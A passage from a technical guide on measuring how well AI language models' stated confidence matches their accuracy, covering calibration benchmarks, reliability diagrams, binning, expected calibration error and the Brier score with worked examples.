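For firms that rent a model, verbalized confidence is often the only cheap option, and it is the score that recent benchmarks have tested most directly on commercial models. ConfidenceBench consists of 200 private multiple-choice questions written by the researchers. They are divided equally among four types: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, finding a specific word from a well-known text, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a given day. The researchers ran 15 models three times each and compared their Brier scores.

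Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 (82.7% against 76.0%), but its stated confidence was slightly less well calibrated.

A model that always gave its overall accuracy a as its confidence would have a Brier score of a(1 − a), which provides another baseline. For Claude Opus 4.6 this baseline is 0.182, and its actual score of 0.103 is better, so its stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with an accuracy of 55.3%, the baseline is 0.247, and its actual score is worse. A firm using that model on such questions would do better to rely on its success rate than on its stated confidence.

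One person also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105. One volunteer's score can't establish how people in general compare with the models. The four-option format makes the task easier than judging a free-text reply, because a blind guess has a known chance of being right.

### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic problems from law school admission tests. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic problems, where accuracy was 58.6%, but mostly underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect.

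Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty and little else. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then guesses their age at death. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare it with the probability the model stated.

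| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The actual chance of success fell by 82 percentage points from the easier version to the harder one, but stated confidence fell by only 46. Confidence moved in the right direction, but too little. That is enough to produce the effect, in which confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Reasoning models did much better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

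Because of the hard-easy effect, a fixed threshold in a static trust model is stricter for some questions than for others. If a firm sets a threshold of 0.9 for a mixture of easy and hard messages, the AI will probably be wrong more often on the hard messages that pass than on the easy ones.

### Results for newer models

AI companies rarely publish calibration figures for new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public documents for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two small outside studies provide results for models from the summer of 2026.

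In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. It gave a probability for each, then attempted them. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, with computer-checked proofs.

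The scores were still useful for ranking. A randomly chosen solved problem scored higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes. The design also favours overconfidence, because a model that lists only the problems it expects to solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. But a 51-point gap on extremely hard problems is what one would expect from the hard-easy effect.

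*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on more ordinary office work. In a quiz on reading charts and tables, GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, close to its accuracy, while Fable 5's was too cautious at 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average stated confidence was 97.8%, but it was right 84.3% of the time.

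The order changed when the models had to combine facts from several financial documents. Among answers in the highest confidence band, Fable 5 stated an average confidence of 94.5% and was right 94.8% of the time, while GPT-5.6-sol stated an average of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. This test had only 41 questions, which each model answered three times, and an audit found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the software graded the answers. If the pattern holds, a model's calibration on one task is a poor guide to its calibration on another.

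### How training changes confidence

A language model first learns to predict text, which, like a classifier's usual training, favours accurate probabilities. If similar questions in the training text have the answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, the best prediction is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This stage rewards good answers, and choosing A every time earns the most reward. The model's probability for A therefore moves towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

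OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model became less well calibrated after training on human feedback. Asking a model to state its confidence can help. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, and found that this verbalized confidence was typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often halving the expected calibration error (ECE).

More recent evidence supports the diagnosis better than the remedy. Müller and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in five families and found that many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option, whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception. Reasoning models differed by developer. gpt-oss also put nearly all the probability on one option, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which explore several options in their reasoning, kept their probabilities spread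 out and were calibrated about as well as base models, or better. The researchers couldn't see how the companies trained these models, so they can't say which step makes the difference. Verbalized confidence also failed in their tests, so the 2023 advice to ask for a number no longer holds as a general rule.

The way benchmarks are graded may add to models' overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so training for high scores teaches it to guess. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model would score better by abstaining whenever its chance of being right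 was below 50%.

The grading rule can change which model looks better. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank Mythos 5.1 higher.

Developers can also reward calibration directly. In one scheme, the model states a confidence q with each answer and scores 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. Its expected reward is highest when q equals p, its actual chance of being right. If p is 0.6, for example, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1. The expected reward for stating p is p², which rises with p, so the scheme rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

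Training for calibration works, but what a model learns may not carry over to new subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' true accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how consistently the model would give the same answer. Such a model has in effect learned to estimate the result of repeated sampling without doing it. This saves money but, like repeated sampling, misses mistakes the model makes every time. A firm that trains a model or a probe to predict accuracy should therefore use questions from its own task.

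### Specifying the score

Methods that aim to measure the same confidence can give very different numbers. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three methods to the same reasoning text. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, average confidence was 0.82 using the model's internal activity, 0.70 using repeated sampling and 0.61 using token probabilities. Only 11.2% of its final answers were right. The methods rate individual reasoning steps, so their scores do not directly forecast the accuracy of final answers. With a threshold of 0.65, the average step would pass under the first two methods and fail under token probabilities.

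A policy of sending everything above 0.9 is therefore incomplete until the firm specifies how it computes the score, because changing any part of the method can change what 0.9 means. For verbalized confidence, the method includes the exact prompt and the model version. For agreement, it includes the number of samples, how random they are and the rule for grouping them.

The firm can compare candidate scores on its own calibration set. With a rented model, it might start with verbalized confidence, then test whether agreement among a few samples separates right from wrong answers well enough to justify the cost. If the model has open weights, the firm can also try a probe. When a reply contains a fact the firm has on record, such as a delivery date, looking up the order and correcting the reply is better than estimating whether the date is right.

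## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed accuracy against stated confidence. A firm can use one to check whether its chosen confidence score is calibrated. If it is, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

The diagram comes from weather forecasting. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace it to reliability tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920. These tables grouped forecasts by their stated probability and gave the frequency of the event in each group. Later researchers turned such tables into plots, and the usual reference is Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's 1977 paper on forecasts of precipitation and temperature. Machine-learning researchers adopted the method in the early 2000s, and OpenAI used it in its 2023 report on GPT-4. When the diagram is drawn for an AI system, the event is usually a correct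 answer rather than something like rain.

### Drawing the diagram

1. Collect outputs on cases the system was not trained on. Record the confidence score of each output and whether it was correct.
2. Sort the outputs into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on.
3. For each bin, plot a point with the mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct outputs on the vertical axis.
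4. Show how many outputs each bin contains, usually as a histogram below the plot.

Some diagrams use the midpoint of each bin instead of the mean confidence. *Probability Verification*, a tool from the US weather agency NOAA, sorts forecasts into 10% intervals with midpoints at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Midpoints can mislead when scores cluster at one end of a bin. Suppose most scores between 0.9 and 1 are close to 0.99, and 95% of the answers in that bin are correct. The midpoint puts the bin exactly on the diagonal, while the mean shows a gap of about four percentage points.

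Suppose the firm has 1,000 labelled answers from its system, 710 of them correct. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the system gives only five different scores.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 175 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
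| All | 1,000 | 710 | 0.71 | |

Every point lies below the diagonal, so the system is overconfident. Its mean confidence is 0.825 and its accuracy is 0.71. Under the 0.9 policy, the 400 answers at 0.95 go to customers unchecked. If the firm trusted the score, it would expect 20 of them to be wrong, but 60 are. Accuracy still rises with every step in confidence, so the score helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

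### Chance variation and consistency bars

Even a perfectly calibrated system produces points off the diagonal, because each bin is a finite sample. The formula for the 95% interval around a success rate also gives how far they are likely to stray. For each bin, the firm can use the stated confidence as p and check whether the observed accuracy falls inside the resulting range.

| Confidence | Answers | Range if calibrated | Observed accuracy |
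|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.85 |

The lowest bin is well inside its range, so its gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The 0.65 bin is just outside its range, but that alone is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated system with five bins has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one point outside its range. The other three points are much too low for chance to explain.

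Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed drawing such ranges on the diagram as consistency bars. They estimate the ranges by simulation, which works with any method of binning. The analyst randomly draws a new set of confidence scores from the original ones, allowing repeats. For each score, the analyst simulates an answer whose probability of being correct equals the score, as it would if the system were calibrated. The analyst then bins the simulated answers, computes the accuracy in each bin and repeats the process many times. Vaicenavicius and colleagues did this 1,000 times and drew each bar from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They also plotted the gap between accuracy and confidence instead of accuracy itself, which makes small deviations easier to see.

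The consistency bar for the 0.95 bin runs from 0.93 to 0.97 and shows the range of accuracies a calibrated system would typically produce. The confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.89, centred on the observed accuracy of 0.85, and shows which true accuracies fit the data. A firm that already knows its system is overconfident will find the confidence interval more useful.

Both calculations assume that the answers are independent. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, showed that this assumption can fail for wind-power forecasts, where consecutive hours resemble each other and ordinary consistency bars are too narrow. They thought it might be acceptable for yes-or-no events if the cases in each bin are scattered over time, but customer messages may not be scattered this way. Suppose the 100 answers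 at 0.65 were responses to 20 questions, each asked by five customers, and the system got all five copies of a question right or all five wrong. The range would widen to between 0.44 and 0.86, and the observed 0.55 would be unsurprising.

### Common shapes

Points above the diagonal show that the system is underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found this on their practically unknowable questions, where high-performing models tended to state 25% confidence, the accuracy expected from random guessing, but were right far more often.

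An S-curve can appear when scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1, like those of T-Tech's critic, which predicts whether an operator will accept an action. Suppose operators accept 10% of the actions scored 0.3 and 90% of those scored 0.7. The critic's scores are then too close to the middle, and the curve runs below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. If the scores are too extreme, the pattern reverses and the curve is flatter than the diagonal. For example, operators might accept 20% of the actions scored 0.05 and 80% of those scored 0.95.

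A shifted base rate bends the whole curve to one side. Suppose a classifier gives each message a calibrated probability of being a refund request, and half the messages in its test data were refund requests. In use, only a fifth are. If refund requests and other messages look the same as before, and only their proportions have changed, the odds at every score shrink by the same factor:

(0.2/0.8) ÷ (0.5/0.5) = 0.25

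A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which become 0.25, or a probability of 0.20. A score of 0.8 now corresponds to a probability of 0.50, and a score of 0.9 to 0.69. The curve lies below the diagonal and meets it only at 0 and 1. Overconfidence in a system's top answers can produce a similar curve, so the shape alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

Verbalized confidence scores often cluster at a few values. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Its curve was almost flat, meaning that its high-confidence answers were not much more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range, and its curve stayed close to the diagonal.

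### How the choice of bins changes the picture

Bins can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of answers. The five points in the example come from ten equal-width bins, of which the lower five are empty. With five equal-width bins, the same answers give only three points.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
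| 0.8 to 1.0 | 650 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The system still looks overconfident, but the diagram no longer shows that answers given with 0.95 confidence are right 85% of the time and those given with 0.85 confidence only 70%. A firm deciding whether to set its threshold at 0.8 or 0.9 needs that detail.

Too many bins leave too few answers in each. If the firm had 1,000 varied scores in 100 bins, each bin would hold about ten answers. Ten answers with a true accuracy of 0.85 can easily include anywhere from six to ten correct ones, so the curve would zigzag even for a calibrated system.

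Equal-count bins each hold about the same number of answers, which makes the points similarly precise. But where scores are rare, a single bin may cover a wide range. Tied scores can also make the bins unequal. In the running example, the closest the firm can get to three equal groups is 350, 250 and 400 answers. The first group combines the scores 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 into one point with a gap of about 0.11, which hides that the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.15.

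With real data, a small change in the number of bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, with only 86 forecasts for each method. For one method, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different, and the ten-bin version had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25%. In *Calibrate* (2022), going from 8 to 10 bins also greatly changed the diagram for a classifier trained on breast-cancer data.

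Because of this sensitivity, analysts can choose, deliberately or not, the bins that make a system look best. In a later paper also called *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) describe one rule that removes this choice, which is to use the largest number of equal-count bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

### Isotonic regression and the CORP diagram

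Isotonic regression derives the bins from the data. It finds the curve with the smallest squared error among all curves that never fall as confidence rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this curve. The analyst first sorts the answers by confidence and records 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, then compares that average with the value before it.

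| Confidence | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

In this example with eight answers, the wrong answer at 0.63 follows a correct one at 0.58, so the algorithm pools them and gives both an estimate of 0.50. It also pools the wrong answer at 0.84 with the correct one at 0.77. Their average of 0.50 is lower than the estimate of 1 for the answer at 0.70, so the algorithm adds that answer to the pool and gives all three an estimate of 0.67. Pooling stops there because 0.67 is higher than the previous pool's estimate of 0.50.

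Each run of equal estimates acts as a bin, and its height is the share of correct answers in it. The CORP diagram, introduced by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, plots these estimates against the original scores. CORP stands for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and "PAV", the initials of the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The method has no settings to choose, so anyone who applies it to the same data gets the same curve. In the running example, accuracy already rises from 0.50 to 0.85 across the five scores, so the algorithm pools nothing and the diagram keeps the same five points.

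The CORP curve for the European weather centre's Niamey forecasts has two long flat sections. It rained 12.5% of the time when the forecast chance of rain was between 17% and 38%, and 48% of the time when the forecast was between 40% and 81%. Within each range, a higher forecast did not reliably mean a higher chance of rain.

In simulations, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins and several equal-count schemes, at every sample size tested. However, the simulated forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so they met the method's assumption that the true curve never falls. That assumption is usually sensible, but a language model might write "100" by default and be right less often than when it writes "95". As *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains, a CORP diagram shows such a reversal as a flat section. The firm would see that the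 higher score adds nothing, but not that it goes with lower accuracy.

### Kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing replaces the bins with a moving average. To estimate accuracy at a confidence level t, it averages the outcomes yᵢ of all the answers and gives more weight to those whose scores fᵢ are close to t:

estimate at t = Σ K(t, fᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(t, fᵢ)

The weight K usually follows a bell curve, whose width σ is called the bandwidth. An answer one bandwidth from t gets 61% of the full weight, and an answer three bandwidths from t gets about 1%.

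Suppose the firm wants an estimate at 0.80 with a bandwidth of 0.05. The scores 0.75 and 0.85 are each one bandwidth away, and 0.65 and 0.95 are three away. The 0.55 answers have almost no weight.

(0.61 × (90 + 175) + 0.01 × (55 + 340)) / (0.61 × (150 + 250) + 0.01 × (100 + 400)) ≈ 0.67

Repeating the calculation at many levels produces a smooth curve. Near 0 and 1, where scores lie on only one side, Błasiok and Nakkiran use a kernel that reflects weight back from the edge, which reduces the bias there.

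The bandwidth still matters, just as the number of bins does. A bandwidth that is too small makes the curve jagged, and one that is too large flattens it towards the overall accuracy. Błasiok and Nakkiran increase the bandwidth until it equals the calibration error measured at that bandwidth. Their smoothed error never rises as the bandwidth grows, so only one bandwidth meets this condition. Badly calibrated systems therefore get more smoothing than well-calibrated ones.

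The rule smooths too much in the running example. All five gaps have the same sign, so the smoothed error equals the overall gap of 0.825 − 0.71 = 0.115 at every bandwidth, and the rule sets the bandwidth to that value. At a confidence of 0.95, the curve then gives an accuracy of about 0.80 instead of the 0.85 in the data, because such a wide bandwidth mixes in less accurate answers with lower scores. Błasiok and Nakkiran themselves recommend separate bins for systems that use only a few scores, such as Finnish rain forecasts issued in multiples of 10%.

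Researchers now use smoothed diagrams for language models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues drew them for verbalized confidence, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies them to semantic confidence, with a fixed bandwidth of 0.05. Its diagrams also mark the average confidence and accuracy with a cross, which would be at 0.825 and 0.71 in the running example. The thickness of the line varies with the number of answers.

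*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proposes plotting cumulative differences, which requires neither bins nor bandwidths. The analyst sorts the answers by confidence and keeps a running total of correct answers minus the number expected from the scores. In the running example, the total falls to −5 after the 0.55 answers, then to −15, −37.5, −75 and finally −115. The line is steepest where the gap is largest, at 0.75 and 0.85. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) object that such plots are harder to interpret because the reader has to judge slopes instead of heights.

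### What the diagram hides

A diagram contains no evidence about scores that the system never gave. In the running example, no answer scored below 0.55, so the firm can't tell how accurate an answer scored 0.35 would be. Smoothing can hide such gaps. The estimate of 0.67 at a confidence of 0.80 came entirely from answers with other scores. Readers therefore need to know how many answers received each score. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide to how Britain's weather service checks its seasonal forecasts, also covers the sharpness diagram, which shows how often the forecasters used each probability.

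Points on the diagonal don't guarantee useful scores either. The 2023 paper by Dimitriadis and colleagues compares solar flare forecasts from several agencies. NOAA's and the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were both well calibrated. When the researchers counted a probability above 50% as a prediction of a flare, NOAA was wrong on 20.5% of days and the Korean agency on 27.3%. Predicting no flare every day would have been wrong on 30.3%, so the Korean forecasts were only slightly better.

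Rescaling can create the same problem. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026), language models rated texts for qualities such as politeness. Several rescaling methods often cut the calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but largely by moving the confidence scores close to the overall success rate. The points would then lie near the diagonal but close together, and the scores would be little better than a constant score. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle, but cannot improve a forecast's resolution, its ability to separate cases with different outcomes.

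*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* shows discrimination with separate confidence histograms for correct and wrong answers. In the running example, 48% of the correct answers have a confidence of 0.95, compared with 21% of the wrong ones. If the two histograms had the same shape, the score would be useless for choosing which answers to check.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 1 contains 100 answers scored 0.85, of which 95 are correct, and 100 scored 0.95, of which 85 are correct. The mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the point lies on the diagonal even though both scores are off by 0.10. More answers would not reveal the problem unless the firm also made the bins narrower. When errors cancel between kinds of question with the same score, narrower bins do not help, and the firm can detect the errors only by drawing a separate diagram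 for each kind.

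## Measuring miscalibration

A reliability diagram shows where a system's confidence is too high or too low, but comparing two systems is easier with a single number. Lane counted 82 calibration metrics in 2025 and estimated that about ten new ones had appeared each year since 2017.

### Expected calibration error

Most papers report the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced in 2015. The analyst sorts the answers into bins, as for a reliability diagram, and finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin b:

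ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the running example of 1,000 answers, each of the five scores has its own bin, and the ECE is

0.005 + 0.010 + 0.0225 + 0.0375 + 0.040 = 0.115

The last term, for instance, is the gap of 0.10 at a confidence of 0.95 times 0.4, the share of answers with that score. On average, confidence is off by 11.5 percentage points. Because the system is overconfident at every score, the ECE here equals mean confidence minus accuracy, 0.825 − 0.71.

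The ECE gives the size of the error but not its direction. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training robust image classifiers, describes a signed version that drops the absolute value, so a positive result means overconfidence. The running example scores +0.115. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the signed version, though Chiron and colleagues consider this rare in practice. For example, the critic with the S-shaped curve has gaps of 0.20 in opposite directions at 0.3 and 0.7. If it gave both scores equally often, its signed error would be 0 and its ECE 0.20.

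The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, 0.15 in the running example. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, suggests it for applications where averaging must not hide large errors. However, a bin with only a few answers can determine the maximum. A firm with a 0.9 threshold may need only the gap in the 0.95 bin, which is 0.10, because all its unchecked answers come from that bin.

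### How bins and chance distort the ECE

In the running example, the ECE is 0.115 whichever bins the firm uses, because the gaps all have the same sign and can't cancel. For other systems, the choice of bins can change the ECE. In the earlier example where errors at 0.85 and 0.95 cancelled within one bin, the ECE is 0.10 with a bin for each score and 0 with a single bin.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, construct a more extreme case, in which the forecast is always off by the same amount but alternates between too high and too low. With an error of 0.2 and 25 such cycles, the true mean squared gap is 0.04, but ten bins of any widths would show at most 0.016. Few real systems behave like this, since accuracy usually changes smoothly with confidence.

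Chance, by contrast, raises the ECE. In a bin of 100 answers with a true accuracy of 0.80, the observed accuracy is off by about 0.03 on average, and the ECE counts misses in either direction as miscalibration because it uses absolute differences. If the system in the running example were perfectly calibrated, its ECE would still average about 0.02 with 1,000 answers and about 0.06 with 100. Using more bins increases this chance error because each bin has fewer answers. The firm therefore has to choose between wide bins, which can hide real miscalibration, and narrow bins, which add more chance error.

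In an early study of this bias, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated systems whose true calibration error they knew. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated systems, and that bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate results than bins of equal width. They also proposed a version of ECE that sets the number of bins by the rising-accuracy rule from the previous section. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this version for language models.

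More recent tests support the advice on equal-count bins. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared 17 estimators with the true calibration error, using predictions from 176 real yes-or-no classifiers and new outcomes generated from known calibration curves. Most estimators that used the same outcomes to fit a curve and measure the error overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials. Even so, the ECE with 15 equal-count bins was among the more accurate estimators, while the usual version with 15 equal-width bins did worse.

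Chatterjee and Barber prove that when scores can take any value in some range, every method of estimating the squared version of the ECE will be badly wrong for some possible system, however much data the analyst collects. The firm's system avoids this problem because it gives only five scores, each with at least 100 answers.

### The constant forecast

Suppose the firm replaces every score in the running example with 0.71, the overall accuracy. All 1,000 answers now fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE drops from 0.115 to 0. But the firm can no longer use the scores to decide which answers to check. On new data the ECE would stay small, though not exactly 0, as long as the success rate held.

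A measure of discrimination exposes the problem. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The running example has 710 correct answers and 290 wrong ones, which make 205,900 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 116,625 pairs and ties in 43,900, so

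AUROC = (116,625 + 43,900/2) / 205,900 = 0.67

The constant forecast ties in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random scores. A perfect ranking gets 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.67 but ruin the calibration. The ECE and the AUROC therefore cannot replace each other.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

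Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

At a confidence of 0.95, the Brier score's penalty is 0.0025 for a correct answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one. The average over the running example is 0.2035. Brier's original formula sums over both outcomes and would give 0.407, so readers need to check which version a paper uses.

Log loss, the negative log-likelihood used in training, is the other common choice:

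log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y_i log c_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − c_i)]

With natural logarithms, a correct answer at 0.95 costs 0.05 and a wrong one 3.00.

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules: a system gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is not proper. Suppose a system can separate its answers into two equal groups, one where each answer has a 95% chance of being right and one where each has a 47% chance. Reporting 71% for every answer would give a perfect ECE, but a worse Brier score and log loss than reporting the true chances.

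The Brier score and log loss can rank the same forecasts differently. The constant forecast of 0.71 has a Brier score of 0.2059 and a log loss of 0.602. The system's own forecasts have a slightly better Brier score, 0.2035, but a worse log loss, 0.618. The main reason is the 60 wrong answers at 0.95. Each receives 1.8 times the penalty it would receive under the constant forecast by the Brier score, and 2.4 times by log loss.

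Log loss becomes infinite if a system is wrong even once with 100% confidence, which is a practical problem for language models that write "100" as their confidence. Developers can cap confidence at, say, 99.9%, but the result then depends on the cap. Lane adds that some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels, and a single mislabeled example can have a large effect on the log loss. For a similar reason, Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score as the main measure for their CalArena benchmark.

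A good Brier score doesn't prove good calibration. A system that always states 0.85 and is right 95% of the time is miscalibrated, but its Brier score of 0.0575 is far better than the calibrated constant forecast's 0.2059 because the system makes fewer mistakes.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these effects. Take all the answers with the same confidence c, and let a be the share that are correct. Their mean squared error is

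a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the variance of the outcomes, which would remain even if the firm corrected the score to a. Averaged over all the answers, this variance equals the variance in the whole set minus the part that the scores account for. If w is the share of answers with each score and ā is the overall accuracy, then

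Σ w a(1 − a) = ā(1 − ā) − Σ w(a − ā)²

Putting the two equations together gives

Brier score = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

Murphy called the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each score differs from the overall accuracy, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

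| Confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00025 | 0.00441 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.00100 | 0.00256 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.00338 | 0.00182 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.00563 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.00400 | 0.00784 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.01425 | 0.01665 |

The uncertainty is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.2059, so the Brier score is

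0.01425 − 0.01665 + 0.2059 = 0.2035

The constant forecast at the base rate has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.2059. The raw scores contain information about which answers are right, but miscalibration cancels 86% of the benefit. Their remaining advantage over the constant forecast is 0.0024, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.0044, so with 1,000 answers it could easily be chance.

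The split also shows how much the firm could gain by correcting the scores. Removing the whole reliability term would lower the Brier score to 0.189, about 8% below the constant forecast's score. Lowering it further would require scores with more resolution.

The calculation is this simple only because many answers share each score. Lane points out that when every answer has a different score, each group contains one answer, with an accuracy of either 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty and reliability equals the whole Brier score, so the split is useless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends the reliability term as an alternative to the ECE that needs no bins. Its definition doesn't require them, but with continuous scores an analyst still has to estimate accuracy at each score, using bins or a fitted curve. The CORP method uses isotonic regression for this,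 but in the V-ECE tests it was among the methods that fit and measure on the same answers, and these methods tended to overestimate the error.

### Measures that need no bins

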